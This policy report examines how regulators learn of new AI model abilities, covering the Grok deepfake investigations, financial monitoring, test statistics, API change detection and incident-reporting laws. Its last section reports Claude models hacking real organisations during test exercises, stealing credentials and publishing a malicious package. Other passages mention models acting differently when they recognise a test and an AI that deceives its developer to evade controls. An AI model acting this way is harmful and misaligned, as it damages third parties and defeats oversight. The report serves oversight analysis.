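The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. A news report put the total at 1.8 million. The Commissioner did not endorse a number, but noted that the companies did not deny having such images on their services. Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, examined over 20,000 images that Grok made in the last week of December. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger.

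Canada's Commissioner was the first of three data protection authorities to open a formal investigation. The others were the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in Britain and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which is X's lead data protection regulator for the whole EU. The table counts days from 24 December, when X finished introducing the button.

| Date | Day | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
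| 28 December 2025 | 4 | X and xAI | Began investigating the images |
| 8 January 2026 | 15 | xAI | Blocked such requests to @Grok and limited its image tools to paying users |
| 14 January | 21 | xAI | Extended the block to its app and the chatbot inside X |
| 15 January | 22 | Canada's Commissioner | Opened an investigation of xAI and widened an existing one of X |
| 3 February | 41 | ICO | Opened formal investigations of both companies |
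| 17 February | 55 | DPC | Announced an inquiry into X |
| 11 June | 169 | Canada's Commissioner | Found that both companies had broken privacy law |

All three authorities opened their investigations after xAI had introduced its main restrictions. The DPC had been in contact with X since the first media reports, according to Security Affairs' *Irish regulator probes X after Grok allegedly generated sexual images of children*, so the formal date of its investigation makes it look slower than it was. Some governments acted faster. AFP's *EU opens data probe into X over Grok AI deepfake images* says that some countries moved to block Grok entirely in January.

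The restrictions only partly worked. In March X told the Commissioner that violations by Grok had fallen by about half, but did not say what number had halved. On 12 June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that still found such images on Grok. The Commissioner recorded the case as unresolved.

X and xAI agreed to annual outside audits of their safeguards and to quarterly reports with statistics. The Commissioner could use those reports to learn of failing safeguards before the next press coverage. The ICO and the DPC do not appear to have published decisions as of early December 2026.

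### How the authorities found out

**Impact assessments** should give authorities the earliest warning of a new risk, but authorities usually read them after something has gone wrong. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to assess a risky use of personal data before it begins, and to review the assessment when the risk changes. The organisation keeps the document, and has to consult the authority only if it cannot reduce a high risk.

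The Commissioner's findings show that such a document can lag far behind a model. X had assessed the image model that Grok used from December 2024, but it did not add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, eight months after the launch and well after the scandal. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, reasoning that the account involved no new processing of data. The Commissioner accepted this but objected that the account's effect on privacy was quite different because it published its images to everyone in the thread.

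xAI had in fact thought of sexual exploitation and blackmail. It rated the occasional sexual deepfake as a low risk because of its safeguards, and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them at once. An authority could reduce this problem by publishing a list of changes that always require a review, such as a new model version, a new place where users can reach the model, or a new way to share its output. The DPC's inquiry covers whether X complied with Article 35, so its decision may clarify when a company has to look again.

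**Complaints** depend on victims knowing what happened. In the Grok case, many victims could see the images or hear about them from friends, but by 6 March X had removed only 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. That figure covers one country and one service, so it is not comparable with the worldwide estimate of three million, but it suggests that an authority counting complaints would have badly underestimated the problem. Complaints would work even less well for re-identification, because nobody tells a scientist that an agent has identified them from an anonymous interview.

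**Press reports** prompted all three investigations. The ICO (2026) acted "following reports" that people had used Grok to make sexual images without consent. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) gave much the same reason for widening an investigation of X that had begun with a complaint in February 2025. But reporters had described the ability months before December. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that @Grok would undress women in photographs at users' request, and in August The Verge reported that Grok Imagine had made a topless video of a famous singer. The authorities acted when the number of images became enormous. An earlier investigation might have stopped the ability from reaching so many users.

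The DPC already had an inquiry into Grok open at the time. Since April 2025 it had been examining X's use of personal data to train its models, AFP reports. The new danger came from the images Grok generated rather than from the training data the inquiry was examining.

**Authorities' own tests** could have detected the change in July. An official could have asked Grok Imagine to alter a photograph of a consenting adult colleague and repeated the request after each update. Tests involving images of children would need special legal permission, because making such an image is a crime in many countries, even for a tester.

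Re-identification is also cheap to test. An authority could repeat the Hacker News experiment on 338 volunteers for $338 to $1,352 in model fees, or $1 to $4 a profile. It would have to build its own agent, because Lermen and colleagues withheld theirs to prevent misuse. Some authorities have begun to develop technical tools. In 2025 France's authority, the CNIL, started PANAME, a project to build software that checks whether a model leaks personal data it was trained on. Such software would not have flagged Grok, because Grok worked from pictures that users supplied.

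### Orders to stop processing

Once an authority in the EU knows about a risk, it can order a company to stop processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. Italy did this to OpenAI in March 2023, shortly after a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and control over their data. Italy's later order against DeepSeek was less effective, since people could still download the model's weights. Both orders concerned how a company handled data, and neither responded to a new model ability.

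Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, finished investigating X and xAI in less than five months, which is quick for a case against two large companies. But he could only recommend that they suspend Grok Imagine until they had shown that their safeguards worked, and they refused. "I can't force them to do it," Dufresne said, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*.

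Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had more success with a narrower request. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that X's Grok Bot agent had collected. X confirmed that it had paused this, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). The DPC could have issued an order if X had refused. X also had less to lose, because it gave up a source of training data but kept the product running.

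An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures took effect in the first week of December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced its existing ones, since the European Commission was already investigating X under the EU's law on online platforms. The ban lets an authority test a tool for the forbidden ability without first establishing who consented to what. But lawmakers can only ban an ability they already know about, and this ban took effect almost a year after the wave of such images.

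A similar ban on re-identification would be harder to write, because an agent identifies people with the same searching and reasoning it uses for honest research. If someone runs an open-weight model privately, the authority may not know whom to order to stop. It could still order the university in the example to take its interviews offline, which would at least make them harder to find.

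## Monitoring data and direct tests of models

A data protection official could have discovered what Grok Imagine did to photographs by uploading one. Financial supervisors seldom test models this way. They mostly collect data about the firms they supervise, and those data show which firms use AI, what they use it for and who supplies it.

### What the FSB's indicators measure

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests about 25 indicators for tracking AI in finance. The table groups them by what a change in each would show.

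| Subject | Indicators | What a change would show |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Inventories of uses, share of firms using AI, patents, job adverts, technology spending | Adoption |
| Suppliers | Share of applications from outside suppliers, number of critical services that depend on one supplier | Dependence and concentration |
| Suppliers | Cost and performance of widely used AI services | Capability |
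| Markets | Number of firms using each pre-trained model, links between AI use and price swings, autonomy of trading models | Concentration and side effects |
| Cyber | AI-related attacks, incidents inside firms and at suppliers, AI used in defence | Harm already done, and adoption |
| Model risk | AI's share of firms' models, supervisory findings, degree of automated decision-making | Adoption and quality of controls |
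| Fraud and disinformation | AI fraud cases, false news campaigns, customer complaints | Harm already done |

Only the comparison of cost and performance measures what models can do. The FSB would take the figures from sources such as the public leaderboards LMArena and Artificial Analysis. It would use them to judge whether a bank could replace one supplier's model with another's, but a supervisor could also watch them for a sudden rise. However, GPT-5.5's general score did not reflect its jump in hacking ability, so the supervisor would need a leaderboard for the specific ability it is concerned about.

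The concentration indicators help only after someone else has found a jump, by showing which firms use the model. The FSB acknowledges that authorities have no direct measure of how AI models in different firms affect one another. It cites a study that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price swings, which suggests that many investors rely on the chatbot. Economists could look for similar changes after a model's release. But a release, unlike an outage, doesn't end, so its effect would be harder to separate from everything else that moves markets.

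The data also arrive slowly. In early 2025 the FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Open-weight models take about four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking, so an annual collection could miss the whole period in which firms might prepare. Some public data arrive faster, such as the business survey that the US Census Bureau publishes every two weeks, but its two questions on AI cover only whether a firm uses AI or plans to.

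### Surveys of British firms

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the third survey of AI use by the Bank and the FCA since 2019, found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022 (techUK, *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption*, 2024). The FSB calls these surveys one of the richest public sources on firms' dependence on suppliers. Outside suppliers had implemented 33% of firms' AI uses, up from 17%. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers firms named, up from 18%.

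Even adoption is hard to measure consistently. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 that found 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Large firms adopt AI more often than small ones, so the gap between 21% and 75% probably comes mostly from which firms answered. A rise between two voluntary surveys may also come partly from a change in which firms answered.

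The fourth survey was open until 31 July 2026, with results expected by the end of the year, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). Firms therefore answered within four months of the Mythos announcement, but the results may not be published until more than eight months after it. The survey covers how firms develop and use AI, including agents. The Bank and the FCA could add a question about what the newest models can do that earlier ones could not. A firm with early access to a new model, as JPMorganChase had to Mythos, would have been able to answer it well.

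The Bank also meets market participants outside its regulatory reach to learn about new uses of AI, its deputy governor for financial stability told MPs in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). The Bank works with AISI on the risks of advanced agents. Before the Mythos announcement, an industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. Banks could use the scenarios to rehearse, but someone still had to notice when such attacks became realistic.

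### Supervisory technology and AI that monitors AI

Supervisory technology is the software and data systems that regulators use to monitor firms and markets. Breeden wrote that the PRA is exploring language models that extract data and let supervisors query it in ordinary language. With such a tool, an examiner might take only minutes to find every bank whose documents mention a certain model. But the tool would not reveal that the model can now attack networks if no bank had written that down.

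Financial authorities are also considering AI that monitors other AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) explains why the FSB included this in the June draft of its sound practices. An agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, which is too many for people to check. The FSB expects that a second AI system will increasingly have to alert staff when an agent performs badly or drifts outside set limits. Some securities regulators are experimenting with a similar idea, which their international body, IOSCO, calls "AI as a judge".

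A monitor like this could detect an upgraded agent inside a bank accessing databases it previously could not. It would not cover attackers' models. It also checks the agent against written limits, so an ability that nobody thought to prohibit might not trigger an alert. Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop its practices to address the risks of frontier models (the most capable ones), although some would help.

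Banks' fraud systems come closer to measuring what outsiders can do. In one of the FSB's examples, a large bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day. An AI agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and staff approve each rule it proposes. If a new model made some kind of fraud much easier, the agent might soon propose several unfamiliar rules at once. A supervisor with weekly figures from ten banks could then see whether the pattern was spreading. But those figures would cover fraud already attempted and would not identify the model.

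### How a regulator could test a model

To measure an ability directly, a regulator has to give a model tasks and score the results. Suppose a bank supervisor worries that models are getting better at attacking payment software. It would need to prepare four things:

- **Private tasks.** Specialists write problems based on the sector's own systems, such as finding a flaw that they have planted in a copy of a payment program. Software should be able to check each answer.
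- **A fixed procedure.** Every model gets the same instructions, tools, token budget and number of attempts. Otherwise a higher score may only mean that the testers have improved.
- **A baseline.** The supervisor runs the tasks several times on today's models to learn how much scores vary when nothing changes. It also asks human experts to try them, so that it knows what a pass is worth.
- **Repeated runs.** It runs the tasks again on each new release and after each suspected silent update, and records the date and the exact version.

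Other regulators could use the same design with their own tasks, such as setting prices in a simulated market or identifying volunteers. The FDA's re-benchmarking proposal is similar, but it covers finished devices and mostly how well they do their intended job. The bank supervisor would test the model itself on tasks that no bank wants its assistant to do.

### How many tasks are enough

A small test can mislead because chance can change the score a lot. If a model passes two of 20 tasks in May and five of 20 in June, its pass rate has risen from 10% to 25%, but a gap of that size could easily appear even if the model had not improved.

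The number of tasks depends on two choices. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Power is the chance of noticing a real change. For 5% significance and 90% power:

**Tasks per run = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 1.28 × √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² ÷ (p2 − p1)²**

Here p1 is the old pass rate, p2 is the new one and m is their mean. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 1.28 from the 90% power.

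For a rise from 10% to 25%, m is 17.5%, and the two terms inside the square brackets are about 1.05 and 0.67. Squaring their sum gives 2.98, and dividing by 0.15² gives about 133 tasks. A rise from 10% to 15% is a third as large and needs about 920 tasks, roughly seven times as many.

The tasks have to be independent. Ten versions of one problem with the names changed provide little more information than one, because a model that finds the method will solve them all. The formula also assumes that the two runs use different tasks. A regulator that repeats the same tasks usually needs fewer, because a task that is hard in one run is also hard in the other.

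The regulator should score each kind of risk separately. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, compared several versions of language models and found that tests of particular risks could reveal declines that did not show in overall scores. Overall scores can hide improvements in the same way. Suppose the regulator has five groups of 133 tasks each, and an update raises the pass rate in one group from 10% to 25% while the others stay at 10%. The overall rate rises only to 13%. A test of the overall score would detect this change about 40% of the time, compared with 90% for a test of the affected group.

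But testing five groups at 5% significance each would produce at least one false alarm in about 23% of runs. Testing each at 1% reduces this to about 5%, but the supervisor would then need around 190 tasks per group to keep the same power.

### False alarms, delay and cost

A supervisor that tested a model every day at the 5% significance level would get about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changed. With ten models, it would get a false alarm about every other day, and its staff would soon stop paying attention to them.

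A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms, but a real jump takes longer to detect. The table assumes 133 tasks a day and independent daily comparisons.

| Significance level | False alarms a year | Average wait to detect a rise from 10% to 25% | Average wait to detect a rise from 10% to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 1.1 days | 4 days |
| 1% | 4 | 1.3 days | 11 days |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 2.1 days | 51 days |

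The strictest threshold delays detection of a large jump by about a day and of a small one by nearly seven weeks. The longer delay is serious if an open-weight model may have the same ability in four months.

A cheaper remedy is to repeat the test immediately after an alarm and act only if the second run agrees. At 5% significance for each run, this leaves about one false alarm a year. A rise from 10% to 25% would still trigger both alarms on the first day 81% of the time. The supervisor must also check that its baseline is accurate, because if it relies on a single early run that happened to score low, every later run will look like an improvement.

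Daily testing is also expensive. At the prices AISI recorded for its hacking tasks, running 133 tasks once would cost about $1,660 on Claude Opus 4.5 and $37 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running them daily for a year would cost about $607,000 and $13,600, respectively. Harder tasks with larger token budgets would cost more.

### Detecting a changed model behind the same name

A regulator can avoid most of this expense by first checking whether the model has changed. Further training in one subject tends to alter a model's answers in others, so the check can use short, harmless questions unrelated to hacking.

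*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared a collection of text from a reference version of a model with one from the access point under test. Each model continued paragraphs from 25 Wikipedia articles, about ten times per article. The test counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same piece of text in the same position. If answers match less often across the two collections than within each one, the collections probably come from different models. A tester can estimate how large a gap chance could produce by shuffling the answers between the collections many times and repeating the count each time.

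In simulations, the test by Gao and colleagues had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing a model to save money or adding a hidden watermark to its text. When they gave a Llama model extra training on computer code, the test detected the change from the model's Wikipedia paragraphs. In summer 2024 they checked 31 commercial access points for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. However, the size of a difference was only a moderate guide to ability, accounting for about 39% of the variation in the gap between two versions' scores on a programming test.

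An even cheaper method uses the probabilities a model assigns to every possible token before it writes one. Some suppliers let customers see the highest of these. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token and recorded the probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages over many requests. It could detect a single step of further training.

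Checking a model this way every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran ordinary benchmark questions on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 access points for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability, and none affected the 19 OpenAI access points. The researchers had asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, but two would not give details and two did not reply. A regulator with the power to demand this information could have insisted on an answer.

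Only 23% of the access points that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many suppliers, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the rest that needs only the model's text output. The tester sets the model to give its least random answers, then looks for prompts on which two different first tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change to the weights makes one of the two more likely, and the model starts giving that token every time. If the two tokens are still equally likely, three requests will return the same token by chance a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, the three requests will agree on every prompt by chance about once in a thousand tries.

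At the same prices, hourly checks with this method cost about $2.20 a year. The researchers found suitable prompts for about three quarters of 131 access points. In a separate 23-day trial on 53 access points, they found eight lasting changes. A public notice from the supplier Together AI confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Such checks might also catch faults sooner. In 2025, bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, even though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

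Hourly checks have the same problem with false alarms as daily capability tests. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, address it by adding up evidence across rounds and raising an alarm only when the total crosses a threshold. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests in each round. In trials, it flagged a different model, a new version and a compressed copy in the next round. A slight change to the setting that controls randomness took 18 rounds to detect, which would be 18 hours with hourly rounds or 18 days with daily ones.

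An alarm can reflect a change in how a supplier runs a model rather than a gain in the model's capability. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at the supplier Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. In November 2025, nearly every round on DeepInfra's copy of a Moonshot model triggered an alarm, while Moonshot's own service stayed stable. A regulator should therefore test the developer's own service where it can, and learn which suppliers are always unstable.

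A change that affects only some requests is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for suppliers that secretly answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. The test counts answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give, after allowing for the ordinary settings that honest suppliers choose. With 200 requests and one answer in ten from a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged honest suppliers at most 6.9% of the time. With the same allowance for settings, an adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues detected no substitutions.

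A developer that gives a new version to a tenth of its users first would create the same problem for regulators. But *API-TAIL* needs the advertised model's weights, so a regulator could not use it on Claude or GPT. It also did worst on the case most like a silent update, in which the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. The test never detected the substitution.

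The best plan for a regulator is probably to run a cheap change check every hour and to run the 133 tasks only after an alarm or a new release. If the tasks were run once a month, testing a model at Opus 4.5's price would cost about $20,000 a year instead of $607,000. In the 2025 tracking study, suspected changes came less than once a year per access point, so new releases would probably trigger most of the runs. A change check can't detect better elicitation, because the model stays the same, so the regulator would also have to repeat the tasks when somebody publishes a better way of prompting or equipping a model.

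### What a low score can hide

A low score shows only that the testers did not get the model to do the task. For example, a regulator with a small token budget could easily have rated GPT-5.3 Codex too low. As a precaution, the regulator can give the model ten times the usual budget on a sample of the tasks. If scores are still rising at that budget, the regulator has not found the model's limit.

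Refusals cause a similar error. A model that refuses to attack a payment program scores zero, as does one that can't. If the developer later loosens the safeguards, the score jumps although the model's ability has not changed. This may matter just as much to banks, since more people can now use the ability, but the regulator should record refusals separately so that it can distinguish looser safeguards from new ability. It could also ask the developer for a version without the safeguards.

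Test tasks become less useful if they leak into a model's training data. This is a risk with closed models, because the regulator has to send its tasks to computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The regulator can ask for a contract that forbids training on the tasks, and it can keep some tasks in reserve and use them only occasionally. If a model improves on the regularly used tasks but not on the reserved ones, it was probably trained on the regularly used ones.

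Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a reassuring result may not hold in ordinary use.

A supervisor with private tasks and careful statistics still needs access to the model. In April 2026 it could have bought access to GPT-5.5 or downloaded an open-weight model, but it could not have tested Mythos without Anthropic's permission.

### What the FCA's testing scheme examines

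The FCA runs a scheme called AI Live Testing for firms that have a working prototype and want to try it under real market conditions. The *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* divides the work into three phases. The firm and the FCA first discuss the system, including its intended outcome and who oversees it. They then validate the framework for assessing the system, and finally test it.

The first group of firms joined in October 2025. It included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026). The second group is testing uses such as investment support, payments by AI agents and checks for money laundering.

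People often ask the FCA whether it is testing foundation models. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, says in *AI Live Testing* that the regulator examines the whole AI system, including the model, its controls, the people who supervise it and the setting in which a firm uses it. Towers argues that the risks and benefits of using AI can be understood only in that context.

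This argument works well for the bank's mortgage assistant, because a model's score on a general exam is weak evidence of whether it will mislead a borrower. It does not work for outside attackers, who choose their own context and have no controls for the FCA to examine. Firms also apply to the scheme with products they hope to launch, so none will enter a model because it is good at breaking into banks. The FCA might still discover a new ability if a payment agent did something unexpected during a trial.

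The scheme is too slow to give warning in any case. The second group began testing in April 2026, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Some of the scheme's methods could still be useful elsewhere. The FCA's *FS25/5* (2025) mentions "output-driven validation", which presumably means judging a system by what it produces, as a capability test does.

The FCA has bought some of the expertise it needs from Advai, a British company that specialises in automated testing of AI (FCA, 2025). Find Tender's *AI Live Testing Support*, a public procurement notice, values the technical support contract at £280,560 before tax. The contract ran from 23 September 2025 to 19 June 2026, with an option to extend by three months. That is about £31,000 a month for a scheme that does not test general-purpose models separately. Model fees for a monthly run of 133 tasks would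 be small by comparison, so a regulator is likely to spend more on people than on computing.

The PRA has no testing scheme of its own. At roundtables in late 2025, banks and insurers saw no immediate need for a PRA sandbox (a controlled space for trying new products) and preferred the FCA's schemes, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). But the PRA had asked what would help them adopt AI, and a laboratory that tests models against copies of payment systems would mainly help the PRA, so the PRA should not expect firms to ask for one. It could share the cost with other regulators by forming a joint testing team, with each regulator supplying tasks from its own sector.

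## What incident reports reveal and what they miss

A regulator with no access to a model may still learn about it from incident reports. Many companies must already report serious failures, injuries and data breaches to an authority, often within days. Whether these reports could reveal a capability jump depends on who must report which events, how soon and to whom, and whether the company must identify the AI model and version.

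It matters whether the victim or the developer files an incident report, because victims seldom know which model was used. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an "agentic attacker" that took more than 17,000 automated actions in a few hours, KQED reported. The public learned whose models were responsible five days later, when OpenAI disclosed it. A bank in the same position would have promptly reported the break-in to its supervisor without being able to identify the attacker.

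### The main reporting duties

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties, so it has two rows in the table.

| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | AI model and version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA adverse-event reports | Device makers and importers; hospitals | Death, serious injury or, for makers and importers, a dangerous malfunction | Makers: 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent. Hospitals: 10 working days | FDA; hospitals send most injury reports to the maker | Device model, but no field for the AI model inside it |
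| EU financial incident reports (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Major technology incident | 4 hours after the firm classes it as major, normally within 24 hours of discovery; fuller reports follow | National financial authority | No dedicated field |
| GDPR breach notices | Organisation responsible for the data | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours where feasible | Data protection authority | Not required |
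| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Model, under the code |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | The Act sets no list of contents |
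| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The same | 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Not required |

Only Article 55 has much practical effect in December 2026. It has applied to developers since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to until the rules for high-risk systems take effect, which lawmakers have postponed to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

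A serious incident under the AI Act means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, adds detailed deadlines, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach related to a signatory's model.

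California's trigger is narrower. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. These are death or injury caused by an outsider gaining access to a model's weights, death or injury caused by the developer losing control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

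A developer that files a report in California must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to identify the model involved.

### Which reports reach a sector regulator

Incident reports under FDA rules, DORA and the GDPR go directly to a sector regulator. They come from device makers, financial firms and organisations that hold personal data, so they describe harm to the sector but contain little information about the model. Reports from model developers could contain much more, but they mostly go to offices that don't supervise banks or hospitals.

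California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", so California's bank supervisor could receive one, but the Bank of England is not among the listed recipients. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will anonymise its first annual summary, due from January 2027.

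New York's arrangement for banks is better, perhaps partly by accident. The Department of Financial Services supervises the state's banks and insurers, including the New York branches of many foreign banks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026), and in November the department's digital innovation office, DIGIT, opened registration for developers (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Bank examiners and the officials who read developers' reports will therefore work for the same superintendent.

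The bill text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets the office share reports with other governmental entities at its discretion, but doesn't specify whether these include foreign supervisors. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, instead of building a new one.

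### How well device reports catch AI faults

The FDA has the longest record of collecting reports on products that contain AI, and the results are discouraging. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched the agency's public database for reports about AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports for the 823 devices, but more than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, leaving fewer than 20 reports for all the others.

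The lack of reports about the other 800 or so devices is more likely due to the reporting categories than to the devices hardly ever failing. Device makers report malfunctions, injuries and deaths. A program that gradually becomes less accurate because its patients have changed has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, and a doctor who overrules one bad reading may not think of it as an incident. Babic and colleagues also found that many reports lacked basic information.

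Even when a report exists, it may not show whether AI was at fault. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices and judged that 108 of them, about a quarter, might involve the AI. Another 148 contained too little information to tell.

Recalls reveal faults in AI devices, often quite early, that the adverse-event database captures poorly. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Reuters counted 1,401 adverse-event reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, of which only 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

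These figures concern devices that got something wrong. A capability jump may cause no malfunction, so it would be even harder to find in the database.

### An announcement with no victims

When Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, nobody had yet suffered harm, so none of these regimes required an incident report. No device had malfunctioned, no bank had suffered an incident and nobody had lost personal data. Under the AI Act and SB 53, a new ability to attack computer networks does not count as an incident, even though it could cause future ones.

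California's legislators wrote in SB 53's opening findings that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", but their definition of a reportable incident in most cases requires somebody to be hurt. New York's legislators made a similar statement and adopted the same definition.

The same gap appeared in August, when OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI paused some internal work on the model, according to Fortune (2026), but its assessment of the model's abilities was not a reportable incident.

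Some neighbouring duties come closer:

- Under SB 53, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A summary could mention a new hacking ability before release. But the developer may propose a different schedule, and officials must restrict access to people with a specific need to know.
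- Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they deploy a new model. That duty produces the news on the day of release and no earlier.
- DORA lets financial firms voluntarily notify their authority of a significant cyber threat. A European bank that had tested Mythos in March could have done so, but none is known to have had it.

The New York regulator told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new AI models can require them to update their cyber risk assessments (Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*). An examiner can then ask a bank what it did after a particular release. The bank still has to hear of the release, but the duty doesn't depend on whether it uses the model.

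### The break-ins by Claude models

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three it found, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

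In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

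A wider search covered 481 million transcripts. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The table shows what each regime would have required. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of the organisations by 30 July, when it told the public.

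| Regime | Mythos announcement | Claude break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | No report | No report, unless a medical device failed as a result |
| DORA | Voluntary threat notice at most | If a victim was an EU financial firm and classed the incident as major at once: by 28 July, to its financial authority |
| GDPR | No report | If a victim held data covered by the GDPR and people were at risk: by 30 July, to its data protection authority |
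| AI Act, Article 55 | No incident report | Arguable; by 29 July under the code, to the AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No report | No report |
| SB 53 | No incident report | Probably none; otherwise by 8 August, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force; under the same definition, probably none |

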